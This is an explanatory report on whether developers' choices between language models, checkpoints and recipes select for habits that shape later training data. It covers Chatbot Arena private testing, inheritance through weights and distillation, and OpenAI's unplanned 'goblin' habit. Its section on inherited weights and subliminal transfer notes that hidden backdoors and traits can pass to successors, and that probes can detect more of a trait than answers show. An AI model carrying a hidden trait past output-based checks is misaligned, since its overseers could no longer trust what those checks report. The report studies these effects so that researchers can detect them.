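# Do developers' choices between AI models select for traits that shape future training data?

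## How choosing between models could resemble natural selection

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. The companies that develop these models make many versions, keep the ones that do best on tests, and build later models from those. Meanwhile, text written by the models spreads across the web, where the companies collect much of the text for training later models. As in natural selection, a model's habit could therefore persist because of its effect on later training text, even though nobody picked the habit for that reason.

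### How developers make and replace a model

In pretraining, the first stage of work on a model, the developer gathers a very large body of text, much of it from a crawl (an automated copy of public web pages), and filters out what looks worthless. A training program then feeds this text through a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), and the program adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that came next.

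Post-training turns the pretrained network into a usable assistant by training it further on sample conversations, ratings of its answers, and problems whose solutions a program can check. Along the way, engineers save copies of the network's weights, called checkpoints. They compare checkpoints on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored test questions, then release one checkpoint and drop most of the rest. Developers usually reuse the data mix, filters, architecture, reward signals and training schedule, with edits, for the next model.

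Later, the developer starts a new pretraining run on a newer web crawl. A generation is one pretraining run and every model that comes out of it, so it can include several releases. A lineage is a series of models in which each inherits weights, recipe or data from the one before, and a later model in the series is a successor.

By the time of the newer crawl, the web contains text that the older model wrote. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) calls this a self-consuming training loop, in which new models train repeatedly on the output of earlier ones. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, treats such models as a biological population whose generations are linked through data as well as weights. Much of this training on model output is deliberate. According to Gilestro, machine-generated text makes up over 98% of the data in the documented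 pipelines that leading developers use to shape their models' behaviour.

Suppose model A1 habitually answers maths questions with complete steps that a reader can check, while B1, a rival from another company, gives only the result. Users paste A1's answers into forums, lecture notes and code repositories, so the next web crawl picks up worked solutions that would otherwise not be there. A1's successor, A2, trains on that crawl. If training on worked solutions improves maths ability more than training on bare results, A2 may score higher in maths than it would have if A1 had given only results. A1's habit is a data-shaping trait, which means a stable habit that changes the text available for training later models.

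### Why training does not reward the effect on later text

Nothing in A1's own training favours the habit on account of what it will do for A2. Pretraining lowers a quantity called the loss, which is high when the network gives low probability to the tokens that came next. Let D be the stored training text, cut into pairs of a context *c* and the token *v* that follows it, and let p_θ(*v* | *c*) be the probability that a network with weights θ gives to *v* after *c*. Then

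L(θ) = − Σ D(*c*, *v*) · log p_θ(*v* | *c*),

where D(*c*, *v*) is the share of the text that each pair makes up. The training program computes the gradient of L, meaning how much the loss would change with a small change in each weight, and shifts the weights in the direction that lowers it. In this calculation D is a constant. The crawl is already on disk, and no change in θ alters a word of it.

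If the text did depend on the weights, the gradient would contain an extra term:

∇L = − Σ D · ∇log p_θ − Σ ∇D · log p_θ.

The sum with ∇log p_θ pushes the network towards better predictions of the text it has. The sum with ∇D would push it towards bringing about text that is easier to predict, but that sum is zero for stored text. The worked solutions that A1 puts on the web enter another collection, D′, which the developer assembles only after finishing A1. D′ depends on A1's weights, but it appears only in A2's loss. No step of the procedure computes how A2's loss would change if A1's weights had been different.

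In reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which the model writes answers and gets a score for each, the weights do determine the training text, and the gradient takes account of this. But a rater or a checking program assigns the scores during the run, so the state of the web after A1's release can't affect A1's weights unless somebody builds the quality of a future crawl into the score.

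*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a paper on systems that only predict, likewise argues that training on historical data gives a predictor no reason to account for its own effect on the world. It makes an exception for data that a close predecessor has influenced, which is A2's situation. The paper also considers models that take their own influence into account, for instance by anticipating how readers will react to a prediction. Selection would not require models to do this. A1 may show its steps only because its post-training examples did, and the habit could still spread if something outside the training run favoured lineages that have it. The obvious candidate is an outer loop, a process for choosing between trained learners, which developers run whenever they decide which model or recipe to carry forward.

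### Lewontin's three conditions

Biologists have a short test for whether such a process counts as evolution by selection. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles:

- **Variation.** Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
- **Differential fitness.** Different types survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
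- **Heritability.** Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations.

A population changes for as long as all three conditions hold. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of natural selection, and people apply it to software because it is so general. For inheritance, Lewontin required only a correlation between parent and offspring, which can come from genes or culture. Selection also does not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can eat still undergo selection if one divides faster.

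Whether a trait is an advantage depends on the environment. In a test-tube experiment described in Lewontin's review, Spiegelman and his colleagues let RNA molecules multiply with the help of a copying enzyme. With an inhibitor present, the ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage. Likewise, the fitness of a language model's habit would depend on the tests developers run and the text they collect.

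Lewontin's wording concerns fitness as a whole, but the question about A1 concerns one habit, showing the steps. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), which applies the conditions to AI systems, follows Godfrey-Smith in using a version for a single trait Z: individuals must vary in Z, the population must retain that variation from one generation to the next, and differences in Z must go with differences in fitness. The distinction matters if, for example, lineage A prospers because its owner can afford more chips. Fitness then varies and is passed down within the lineage, so Lewontin's principles hold even though showing the steps contributed nothing to A's success.

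These conditions are also easy to satisfy on paper. Lewontin remarked that biology had plenty of theory about selection on units other than the individual organism but almost no direct verification of it. An argument that model lineages could evolve likewise starts with theory and almost no direct verification.

### What stands for organism, parent and offspring

Commercial language models do not breed, and one has descendants only if its developer makes them. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* compares them to car designs, which do not breed either. Manufacturers work from earlier blueprints, and the reliable or economical designs sell better and so have more influence on later ones. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), by contrast, reports on toy language models that copy themselves, with errors that their copies inherit. These models had inheritance and variation but did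 not show selection, because the simplest ancestor already copied itself too well for an improvement to show. The researchers had to build a deliberately poor copier before they could look for selection.

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) and *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) both match terms from biology with counterparts in AI. The matches below broadly follow theirs, but use a longer generation and a stricter definition of fitness.

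| Biology | Language models |
|---|---|
| Organism | A trained model, its weights fixed at release |
| Parent | A model whose weights, recipe or text go into a later one |
| Offspring | The successor |
| Generation | One new pretraining run and the models that come out of it |
| Variation | Differences in architecture, data mix, filters and post-training |
| Fitness | How much a model or recipe contributes to the next generation, relative to its rivals |

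Both published dictionaries equate fitness with performance, which Dalla Riva takes to be the score on a range of benchmarks. A score is better understood as one cause of fitness, because a checkpoint that tops every benchmark still leaves no descendants if it is discarded, perhaps because it costs too much to run. For an effect that travels through the web, the relevant generation is the interval between crawls. Both dictionaries use shorter generations. Dalla Riva counts fine-tuning, a brief round of further training, as reproduction, and Lo and Zhao count any cycle of improvement as a generation.

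Philosophers of biology distinguish the replicator, the thing that gets copied, from the interactor, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes as the entity that meets the environment as a cohesive whole and on which selection acts directly. The model is the interactor, because developers test the model itself on benchmarks. Afterwards, the developer often copies only the recipe, in which case the recipe is the replicator. A2 may start from new random weights and share none of A1's weights, but it still counts as A1's offspring as long as it resembles A1 more than it resembles competing models.

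Training within a single run happens at a different level from choices between models. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) compare gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights, to the growth of one organism. They compare the choices of developers, consumers and regulators to the forces that decide which organisms survive and multiply. But they also call gradient descent the most salient selection pressure on today's systems, so usage is not settled. Dalla Riva uses "selection" only for what happens between whole trained models and their lineages.

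In practice, models and the data they produce can be selected separately. Yang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Selection Is Not Learning*, study models that train in rounds on tasks they create themselves. After each round, their method freezes the updated model, tests it on fresh questions, and passes it on only if it beats the current one. An archive keeps the useful experience either way, so what a model produced can shape later rounds even after the model is discarded.

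In Dalla Riva's experiment, the outer loop changes a recipe that training never scores. Very small models learned to predict Lisp, a programming language full of nested brackets. Each recipe had a setting α, the fraction of the training code that kept its brackets. Every model trained only to predict the next token. Between generations, recipes had a better chance of becoming parents if their models predicted properly bracketed code better than the same code with the brackets shuffled. Over 25 generations, the average α rose from 0.47 to 0.89. The selected trait alters training data directly through the recipe, and no model writes text for its successor to train on. Dalla Riva notes that model-written text does enter later training sets but leaves that loop out of the mathematics. The paper also treats Lewontin-style dynamics as a hypothesis for real model markets, more plausible in small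 controlled populations.

One reason for such caution is that engineers can see a failure and repair it rather than wait for a lucky variant, and the repair passes to the next model. Lo and Zhao call this Lamarckian evolution, after the old theory that organisms pass on traits they acquire in life. In their model, selection alone can take arbitrarily long when the better-adapted type starts out rare. If learning closes a tenth of the remaining gap in each generation, the gap shrinks to one percent of its original size in about 22 generations, however rare that type was. Deliberate improvement may therefore outweigh a weak selective effect. Lewontin's conditions determine only whether a population changes, so estimating how fast it changes requires the replicator equation, the standard rule by which a type grows in proportion to its fitness advantage over the average.

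### Two requirements for the hypothesis

Showing the steps might raise A1's own score or please its users, and the habit would then spread for reasons unrelated to training data. For the habit to spread because of its effect on data, two separate things must be true.

A2 must inherit the habit of writing out worked solutions as well as the benefit of learning from them. A2 could learn better mathematics from the worked solutions and still answer in a single line, because the raters in its post-training preferred short answers. Its output would then add no worked solutions to the next crawl, and the effect would die out after one generation. Selection also requires more than inheritance. In Gilestro's simplest model, each child learns from a finite sample of its parent's output, and nothing favours one item over another. Items still pass from parent to child, but their frequencies change by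 chance and the rare ones disappear.

The changed data must also help lineages that have the habit more than lineages that lack it. B2, the successor of the terse model, can train on the same web pages as A2. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each would have scored 70 in maths without the worked solutions and that each scores 74 with them. Nobody comparing the two models then has any new reason to prefer A's recipe. If long answers are also expensive to produce, lineage B gets the same gain without that expense, and selection would work against the habit. Selection would favour the habit only if A2 gained more than B2, for example by scoring 74 when B2 scored 71.

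When A's developer picks A1 from among its checkpoints, the worked solutions do not exist yet, so they cannot affect A1's score. They can affect a choice only one generation later. Even then, most of a developer's choices are between candidates for A2 that all descend from A1 and train on the same crawl, so the solutions help each candidate equally and do not change which one is chosen. A1's effect on the web can change a decision only when the candidates come from different lineages, some with the habit in their ancestry and some without, and have benefited unequally from the text A1 left behind.

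## What developers choose between and what each choice rewards

Developers choose between models at three points. They pick one saved version of a model to release, decide how much of its training recipe to reuse, and continue or drop the model line after seeing benchmark results. The candidates differ at each point, and more of the models' own text has reached the web by the later decisions.

### Picking a checkpoint or post-training variant

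The candidates for release are closely related models. They may be checkpoints saved during one training run, or post-training variants, which are copies of one pretrained network that engineers have trained further with different examples, ratings or settings. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues studied 154 checkpoints from each run of a small research model, but usually only the last few checkpoints in a run are serious candidates for release.

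Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at the model developer Cohere, describe the end of a development project in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. The developer typically has several variants left, each better at some tasks but all of similar overall quality. The official pick is a compromise across many tests, and a clear lead on a public leaderboard can tip the decision.

Two teams with small models published accounts of this last step in 2026. *Paritok-4B* (2026) compares the last five checkpoints of a model that shortens the material a coding agent has to read. On 100 held-out samples, the checkpoints were within 3 points of each other in accuracy at deciding what to drop. The checkpoint from training step 2,200 looks best on the published scores, but the team released the one from step 2,000 because only it passed all four tests on real workloads. The final checkpoint had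 the best text-similarity scores, but on one diagnostic workload it compressed more at the setting meant to compress less.

For *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a Tamil-language model, the team wrote its rule for selecting a checkpoint in advance. A checkpoint had to stay within 1.0 of an earlier checkpoint's translation score, use tools at least as well, and give clean answers to questions about its identity and about crises. No checkpoint qualified, so the team waived one identity question. Step 700 was then the earliest checkpoint whose chat score was close enough to the best among those remaining. A manual review gave mixed results, and the first author then chose step 700 for release. Large commercial developers seldom describe checkpoint selection in this much detail.

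A habit such as showing the steps could help or hurt a candidate model's chances at this stage, depending on whether raters like it or it improves test scores. Its effect on future training text comes too late to influence the choice. A developer could estimate that effect beforehand by having each candidate write practice data, training a small model on each batch and comparing the results. But the developer would then be choosing the habit for its effect on data, which is ordinary engineering rather than the hidden selection this report examines.

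### Reusing a recipe for the next run

After releasing a model, developers choose between its current recipe and proposed changes to it. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), which covers the engineering of reinforcement learning, separates this decision from picking checkpoints because the developer is deciding whether a revision should replace the current version. In one system from the survey, researchers hold the model fixed and compare each revision of the instructions and tools around it with the existing set. Only revisions that improve validation scores guide further training.

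The possible recipes are practically endless, and the cost of trials limits how many a developer compares. Developers often train a small model on each candidate recipe, then use the recipe that does best for the large run. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) tested this method by training 1,050 models on 25 data recipes at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion weights, with three random starts each. Some recipes left out all the code in a collection, or all its Reddit posts. Others kept only the top 10% of web pages according to a quality filter, or mixed two collections in different proportions. For about 80% of pairs, the recipe that did better in models with 150 million weights also did better in models with 1 billion. Eight methods of extrapolating from several sizes did no better for the same amount of compute.

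The tests in such trials change from one generation of models to the next. *Olmo 3* (2025), on the Allen Institute for AI's open models, describes an easy set of tests for trials with models under 1 billion weights and a main set for the final pretraining run. The team held back four more benchmarks to guard against overfitting (tuning a model to particular tests). The suite has 43 tasks, with over four times as many benchmarks as Olmo 2's, and tracks maths and coding during pretraining. A habit that improves later models' maths would probably have had more influence on pretraining decisions for Olmo 3 than for Olmo 2.

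A recipe, unlike a checkpoint, is still in use after the model's text has spread. Suppose the recipe for A1 includes post-training examples with every step written out, and the developer reuses it for A2. A2's score then depends partly on text that the recipe brought about through A1. If the developer keeps the recipe because A2 did well, that decision depends partly on the recipe's effect on data, although nobody measured that effect.

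Whether the recipe gets this credit depends on what the developer compares A2 with. A careful team would train A2 twice on the new crawl, once with the old recipe and once with a version that teaches bare results. A1's worked solutions would help both models, so comparing them wouldn't measure the value of those solutions. A less careful team would compare A2 only with A1, see that A2 is better, and keep the recipe because it seems to work. But if the terse rival improved just as much, its developer would keep the terse recipe for the same reason.

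Trials can also favour training recipes whose filters keep worked solutions. They then reward the recipe for using such text, whichever model wrote it, and developers could use the same filter for a lineage of models that never show their steps.

### Continuing or dropping a model line

At this level, the candidates are a small number of whole lineages. Chatbot Arena (also called LMArena or Arena) is a public website where users ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. Singh and colleagues counted 243 public models from 42 providers that were on the site between January 2024 and April 2025, or about six per provider.

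Dalla Riva's mathematics assumes that a lineage is more likely to be kept, copied or built upon the more it succeeds in deployment. In that account, the training loss shapes each model, while benchmarks, deployment and user preferences determine which lineages receive investment. Singh and colleagues also write that benchmarks heavily influence research directions and funding. But developers rarely publish their reasons for ending a lineage, so it is hard to tell how much benchmark scores matter compared with cost or demand.

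Chatbot Arena has a written rule for a related decision, which models to keep on the site. According to Singh and colleagues, the operator may retire a model after 3,000 votes if its series has two newer members, or if more than three providers offer strictly better models at the same price or less. The rule therefore depends on age, price and score. Of the 243 models, 205 had almost stopped appearing in votes, but the operator officially listed only 47 as retired. These figures do not count the lines that developers dropped, because a model can leave the site while its developer continues the line.

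By the time a developer reviews a line of models, text from those models has usually been on the web for at least one model generation. The competing models come from other lineages, so this text could affect the developer's decision. But developers rarely make such decisions, and lines also differ in budget, chips and staff, which could easily hide a small advantage from better training text.

### How timing limits each choice

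The table treats recipe reuse as two cases, because trials on a shared crawl and judgements based on a successor's score have different consequences.

| Decision | Candidates | Usual number | What developers measure | Text on the web by then | Can the choice reward the text's later effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking a checkpoint or variant | Versions of one model | Five to a few dozen | Benchmarks, votes, trial workloads | None from the candidates | No |
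| Choosing a recipe by small trials | Recipes that draw on the same stored text | A few to a few dozen | Benchmark scores of small models | Text from earlier models, open to every candidate | No, because the benefit cancels out |
| Keeping a recipe after its successor's results | The current recipe, judged against earlier or rival models | A few | The successor's benchmark scores | Text from the previous model | Yes, if the successor gained more than its rivals |
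| Continuing or dropping a line | Lineages of one or several developers | Two to a few dozen | Benchmarks, cost, demand | Text from one or more generations | Yes, under the same condition |

Most choices belong to the top two rows, which don't reward the later effect of a model's text. A developer may compare dozens of checkpoints and recipes for every model it releases, but it sees a successor's results only once per generation.

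A1's worked solutions can affect a score only when A2 takes its tests, and by then the developer may have changed the tests, as the Olmo team did. Dalla Riva counts rapid change in what models face after training as a serious departure from the theory, because it alters what selection favours. Such changes are less likely to affect a habit with an immediate benefit than one whose benefit comes a generation later.

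### How much the candidates differ

Developers can select for a trait only if the candidate models differ in it. The smallest differences come from the random seed, a number that sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training text. Van der Wal and colleagues compared fifty pretraining runs, with ten seeds at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Every seed used the same training recipe and documents. Average accuracy hardly depended on the seed. Only two runs, both at the largest size, were more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size, and both had sudden jumps in the training loss.

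The models' individual answers differed much more. Cohen's kappa measures agreement, and is 0 when two models agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. By the end of training, kappa between runs with different seeds was about 0.5. Two models from the same recipe can earn nearly the same score while disagreeing on many questions, so their habits may also differ in ways the score doesn't show. But these differences arise by chance during a run, and a successor that starts from new random weights would not inherit them through the recipe.

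Differences between recipes are easier to pass on, because a developer can reuse the data mix or filter that caused them. How visible they are depends on the test. Magnusson and colleagues found that scores on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, differ widely between recipes, so developers can rank the recipes well using even very small models. Ranking them on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likely continuation of a passage, takes far more computing power. The order can also change as models grow, and the performance curves for different recipes crossed frequently, although some of the crossings may be noise.

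Leaderboard scores of models from different developers are so close that several competing models can fall between two variants of the same model. In an experiment on Chatbot Arena, Singh and colleagues entered two variants of a single Cohere model. The variants scored 1059 and 1097, and nine other models ranked between them. If the site uses the usual chess-style scale, the higher variant would win about 55% of votes against the lower one.

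Some researchers expect models from different developers to grow more alike. Dalla Riva recounts a debate about the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that large networks trained on many tasks converge on a shared internal representation of the world. Later work attributed much of the apparent overall similarity to the size of the models, but found that different models still place the same items close to each other. This debate concerns internal representations, and models with similar representations can still write differently. Dalla Riva also notes that architectures and training practices spread between laboratories. If writing habits converge as well, selection has fewer differences to act on. For example, once every leading model shows its steps, that habit no longer gives any lineage an advantage.

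None of these measurements covers data-shaping traits. In Magnusson and colleagues' tests, a program compares the probabilities a model assigns to a list of possible answers, and the model writes nothing. A1 and B1 could get identical scores even though one always shows its steps and the other never does. Van der Wal and colleagues also used mostly multiple-choice tests. They measured gender bias too, which is closer to a habit, but the results varied so much between seeds that they suspected the bias tests were unreliable. Chatbot Arena users see full answers, but the score records only which answer they preferred.

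Researchers could fill part of this gap with existing models. The PolyPythias release contains about 7,000 checkpoints, and DataDecide has more than 30,000. Researchers could have these models continue the same set of maths problems, count how often each writes out the steps, and compare the differences between recipes with the differences between seeds. If recipes differed no more than seeds, choosing which recipes to reuse would have little effect on the habit. However, results from such small pretrained models would be weak evidence about commercial assistants, whose habits depend heavily on post-training.

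### How noise affects the choices

Small differences between candidates can disappear in random variation. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, studied this for 30 benchmarks. They define a benchmark's signal as the largest gap between any two models' scores, divided by the average score of all the models. Its noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, divided by the average of those scores. The useful quantity is the ratio

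signal-to-noise = (max |m_j − m_k| / mean over models) ÷ (SD of last n checkpoints / mean over checkpoints),

where m_j and m_k are the scores of two models at the end of training.

On ARC Challenge, a harder set of science questions, the accuracy of models with 1 billion weights varied within a 1.7-point range over the last 30 checkpoints of a run. The team also trained ten models that differed only in their starting weights and ten that differed only in the order of the data. On benchmarks where scores varied widely between checkpoints, they also varied widely between these runs, so developers can estimate the noise from a single run.

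The signal-to-noise ratio accounted for about 63% of the variation between benchmarks in how often small trials picked the right recipe. Signal or noise alone predicted this poorly. Reducing noise by either averaging over several late checkpoints or dropping the noisiest parts of a benchmark made the decisions more reliable.

The remaining noise can hide a habit's small benefit. Magnusson and colleagues found that, for some recipes, scores at 1 billion weights varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 points. Suppose A2 and B2 each come from one run with that much noise, and the noise follows a bell curve. If A1's text has given A2 a true lead of 3 points, A2 would score higher than B2 about 86% of the time. With a true lead of half a point, that falls to about 57%. Repeated runs would reduce the noise, but Heineman and colleagues note that training several large models is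 too expensive for most development projects.

Noise also makes it hard to pick checkpoints. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests several rules for finding the best checkpoint when models are trained further on maths. Rules that score the models' written answers did better than a rule based on the probability of a reference answer, and using more test questions helped. But the study could not establish that any of these rules beat keeping the final checkpoint. It also found that developers overstate the gain when they report results on the questions they used to choose the checkpoint.

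### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena provides the best-documented case of developers choosing between many variants by a noisy score. Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and traced the anonymous models in them to their makers. Meta had tested 27 private variants shortly before releasing Llama 4, and Google had tested 10. Meta's total was 43 when variants on a separate leaderboard for image tasks were included. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories. Developers did not have to publish the scores of variants they dropped. Private testing was common on the site. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models.

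If a developer tests several equally good variants and publishes the best score, that score will on average be too high, because the winner was probably lucky with its voters. Singh and colleagues disagree with Arena about the size of this effect. They simulated it and report a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in their summary of findings, but about 50 points for 20 variants in the text. Arena replied that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve of arbitrary width and had no connection with real results on the site. Arena's own estimate is a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which fades as new votes come in.

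The assumed width of the curve is enough to explain these differences. On average, the best of 10 draws from a bell curve is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 20 is 1.87 above and the best of 50 is 2.25 above. The three estimates therefore imply standard deviations of about 65, 27 and 5 points.

A test with real votes gives a better idea of the noise. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model without telling the operator that they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly answered that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary statistical noise. The intervals for the two different variants, at 1059 and 1097, also overlap. Because the gap between the copies was noise, a developer who chose between them by score would have chosen at random. If the reported margins of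 roughly 21 points are 95% intervals, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average, until new votes corrected it.

Arena also denied favouritism. It said that any developer may test as many variants as the site has room for, and that large companies submit more because they build more. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the new model's score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. In an earlier reply, Arena had stressed that it publishes only the score of the released model. Simon Willison objected on his blog that this missed the main problem, which is that companies have an incentive to game the site if they can enter dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the best.

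Arena defends private testing on the grounds that it helps developers find their best models. To the extent that it does, the testing favours variants whose answers please voters within a single conversation. The winning variant's habits can spread across the web after release, but their effect on later training text had no part in the choice.

Testing on the site does affect later training data in another way, because a developer that serves its own model receives every prompt users send it there. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google had received 19.2% of all the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a training experiment, raising the proportion of Arena data from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objects that this benchmark uses 500 fixed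 questions and a language model as judge, so the gain may not carry over to real votes.

The site also shows its best models to users more often, so a high score can bring in more data for the next model. Unlike text on the open web, much of this data goes directly to the developer whose model took part. The developer gets it by entering many variants and ranking high, whether or not any text from its models appears on the web.

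## Inheritance through weights, recipes and reused training data

A developer's choice between models affects the next generation only if the chosen model's traits carry over to its successor. Traits can carry over without passing through the public web if the developer continues training the old model's weights, reuses parts of its training recipe, or fine-tunes the new model on answers the old one wrote.

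| What the developer reuses | Copied | Usually rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | Knowledge, associations, hidden flaws, tokenizer | Answer format, tone, instruction following |
| Recipe | Reward signals, filters, data mix, schedule | The weights and the web crawl |
| Old answers | Wording, layout and visible reasoning | The weights, and whatever the answers don't show |

### Continued training from old weights

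A developer that starts from existing weights keeps most of what the old network learned. According to *Inherited Weights* (2026), the new model inherits the old one's knowledge, associations, opinions and tokenizer, along with any memorised text or hidden backdoors. The old licence still applies. Fine-tuning changes only a small part of the information in the weights and mostly teaches the format of answers. A1's habit of showing its steps is largely a matter of format, so a developer could keep A1's weights and still train the habit away.

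Gilestro followed inheritance through weights over six rounds of training. Each lineage had an adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of a frozen network. Each child started from its parent's adapter and trained on 300 examples of a new skill and 150 of older ones. In lineages that did not have to merge their adapters with others, accuracy on the first skill rose from 0.85 to 0.88. Other lineages had to average their adapter with another lineage's in every round. Their overall accuracy held up for three rounds, then fell from 0.65 to 0.27. Because every child also practised the old skills, the experiment doesn't show how long weights alone would preserve them.

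A new pretraining run normally starts from random weights, so inheritance through weights mostly occurs between releases of the same generation. A habit has to be passed on some other way to reach the next generation.

### Reuse of reward signals and filters

A developer can keep using a recipe after replacing the weights, because the recipe consists of files and settings that can be copied exactly. The recipe includes the reward signal, a program or model that scores answers during reinforcement learning. If A's developer keeps a signal that gives worked solutions high scores, A2 can learn to write them starting from fresh weights, without training on any of A1's answers. A data filter has a similar effect when it lets the same kind of text into each new training set.

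The habit then has to form again in every model, and the rest of the training may make it stronger or weaker. Engineers also don't always know everything that a reward signal favours, so when they reuse one, they may carry over side effects they don't know about.

### Fine-tuning on an older model's answers

Developers also save answers from one model and use them as training examples for the next. *Self-Replicating Language Models* suggests how much less this method passes on than reusing weights. The researchers made their parent model from a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, and the two predicted the same next token 92 to 94% of the time. A child model trained on 2 billion tokens of the parent's output agreed with the parent on 71% of tokens in the parent's own samples, but only 42% in answers to factual questions. The child correctly recalled 28 of 100 facts, compared with the parent's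 79. It retained half of the facts the parent was most confident about and a quarter of the others.

A habit can still last through many rounds of such copying. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) studies subliminal transfer, in which a model picks up a trait from a teacher's output that doesn't mention the trait. In three lineages, a keyword search found the trait in 100 of 180 answers after the first round and 38 of 180 after the tenth. The original network, which had never received the trait, displayed it in none of 300 answers.

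The researchers also used a probe, which measures the trait in the network's internal activity. After ten rounds, the probe's reading was still 47% to 58% of the first teacher's, depending on the layer. Most of the drop came in the first round. After that, the reading fell by 11 to 18 points, while the share of answers showing the trait fell by 34 points. A model can therefore carry more of a trait than its answers show, and a study that measures only answers would underestimate what the model inherited.

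### OpenAI's goblin habit

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes how an unplanned habit spread through the company's models. From GPT-5.1 onwards, they increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. No test score dropped, so nothing pointed to a particular change in training as the cause. In November 2025, after users complained that the model was overfamiliar, the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included. The check found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but these increases did not seem alarming at the time.

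The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation traced them to "Nerdy", a selectable ChatGPT personality. Its system prompt, the standing instruction that the model receives before the user's message, called for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions, so an average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as an average response without that personality.

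The prompt explained only part of the habit. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI had unknowingly rewarded creature metaphors through a signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style. Its researchers compared answers to the same tasks with and without mentions of goblins or gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the signal gave higher scores to the answers that mentioned them.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But during training, creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

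The company also describes a feedback loop. A playful answer that mentions a goblin earns a high reward, so the model mentions goblins more often in the answers it generates during training. Some of those answers then become examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model even more likely to use the word. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". "Raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were also tic words, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

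OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward signal and filtered training data that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. As a stopgap, the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction, which bans goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request. The instruction doesn't change the model's weights. OpenAI gives no goblin rate for a model trained entirely after the clean-up, so its account doesn't show how well the filtering worked.

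The case shows that a habit nobody chose can pass from one commercial model to the next. It may even have passed to a model with a newly trained base. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* reports that GPT-5.5 came from a new pretraining run, in which case it did not get the habit from GPT-5.4's weights. OpenAI's own account of the goblins doesn't mention a new base model.

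That account also doesn't show which of the other routes mattered. GPT-5.5 began training while the faulty reward signal was still in the recipe, and its fine-tuning data contained the tic words. Either or both could have produced the habit. OpenAI could have separated their effects by training the model with and without the examples containing those words, but it reports no such comparison.

The case is much weaker evidence that habits spread because of their effect on later training data. The examples were passed on inside the company, and the reward signal directly favoured mentions of the creatures. OpenAI gives no sign that goblins improved GPT-5.5's scores, or that anyone kept an earlier model because of them. Once engineers understood the habit, they tried to remove it. They would probably be less inclined to remove a habit that users like, such as showing the steps.

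### Family trees among open models

Much more data exists on open models, whose weights anyone can download and train further. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, records the parent of many models it hosts. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses these records to build family trees from 1.86 million models. Some trees are nearly 40 steps deep, but each step is a round of fine-tuning or a similar change, not a new pretraining run.

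To measure resemblance, the researchers compared metadata, the short entries that list a model's licence, languages, task and so on. They turned each model's metadata into a list of numbers, one for each term, and gave more weight to terms that few models use. For two such lists, *v* and *w*, the similarity is

similarity = (*v* · *w*) / (|*v*| |*w*|),

which is 1 if the models use the same terms in the same proportions and 0 if they have none in common. Members of one family were much more alike than random pairs. Five other measures, some based on the models' documentation pages, gave the same general picture.

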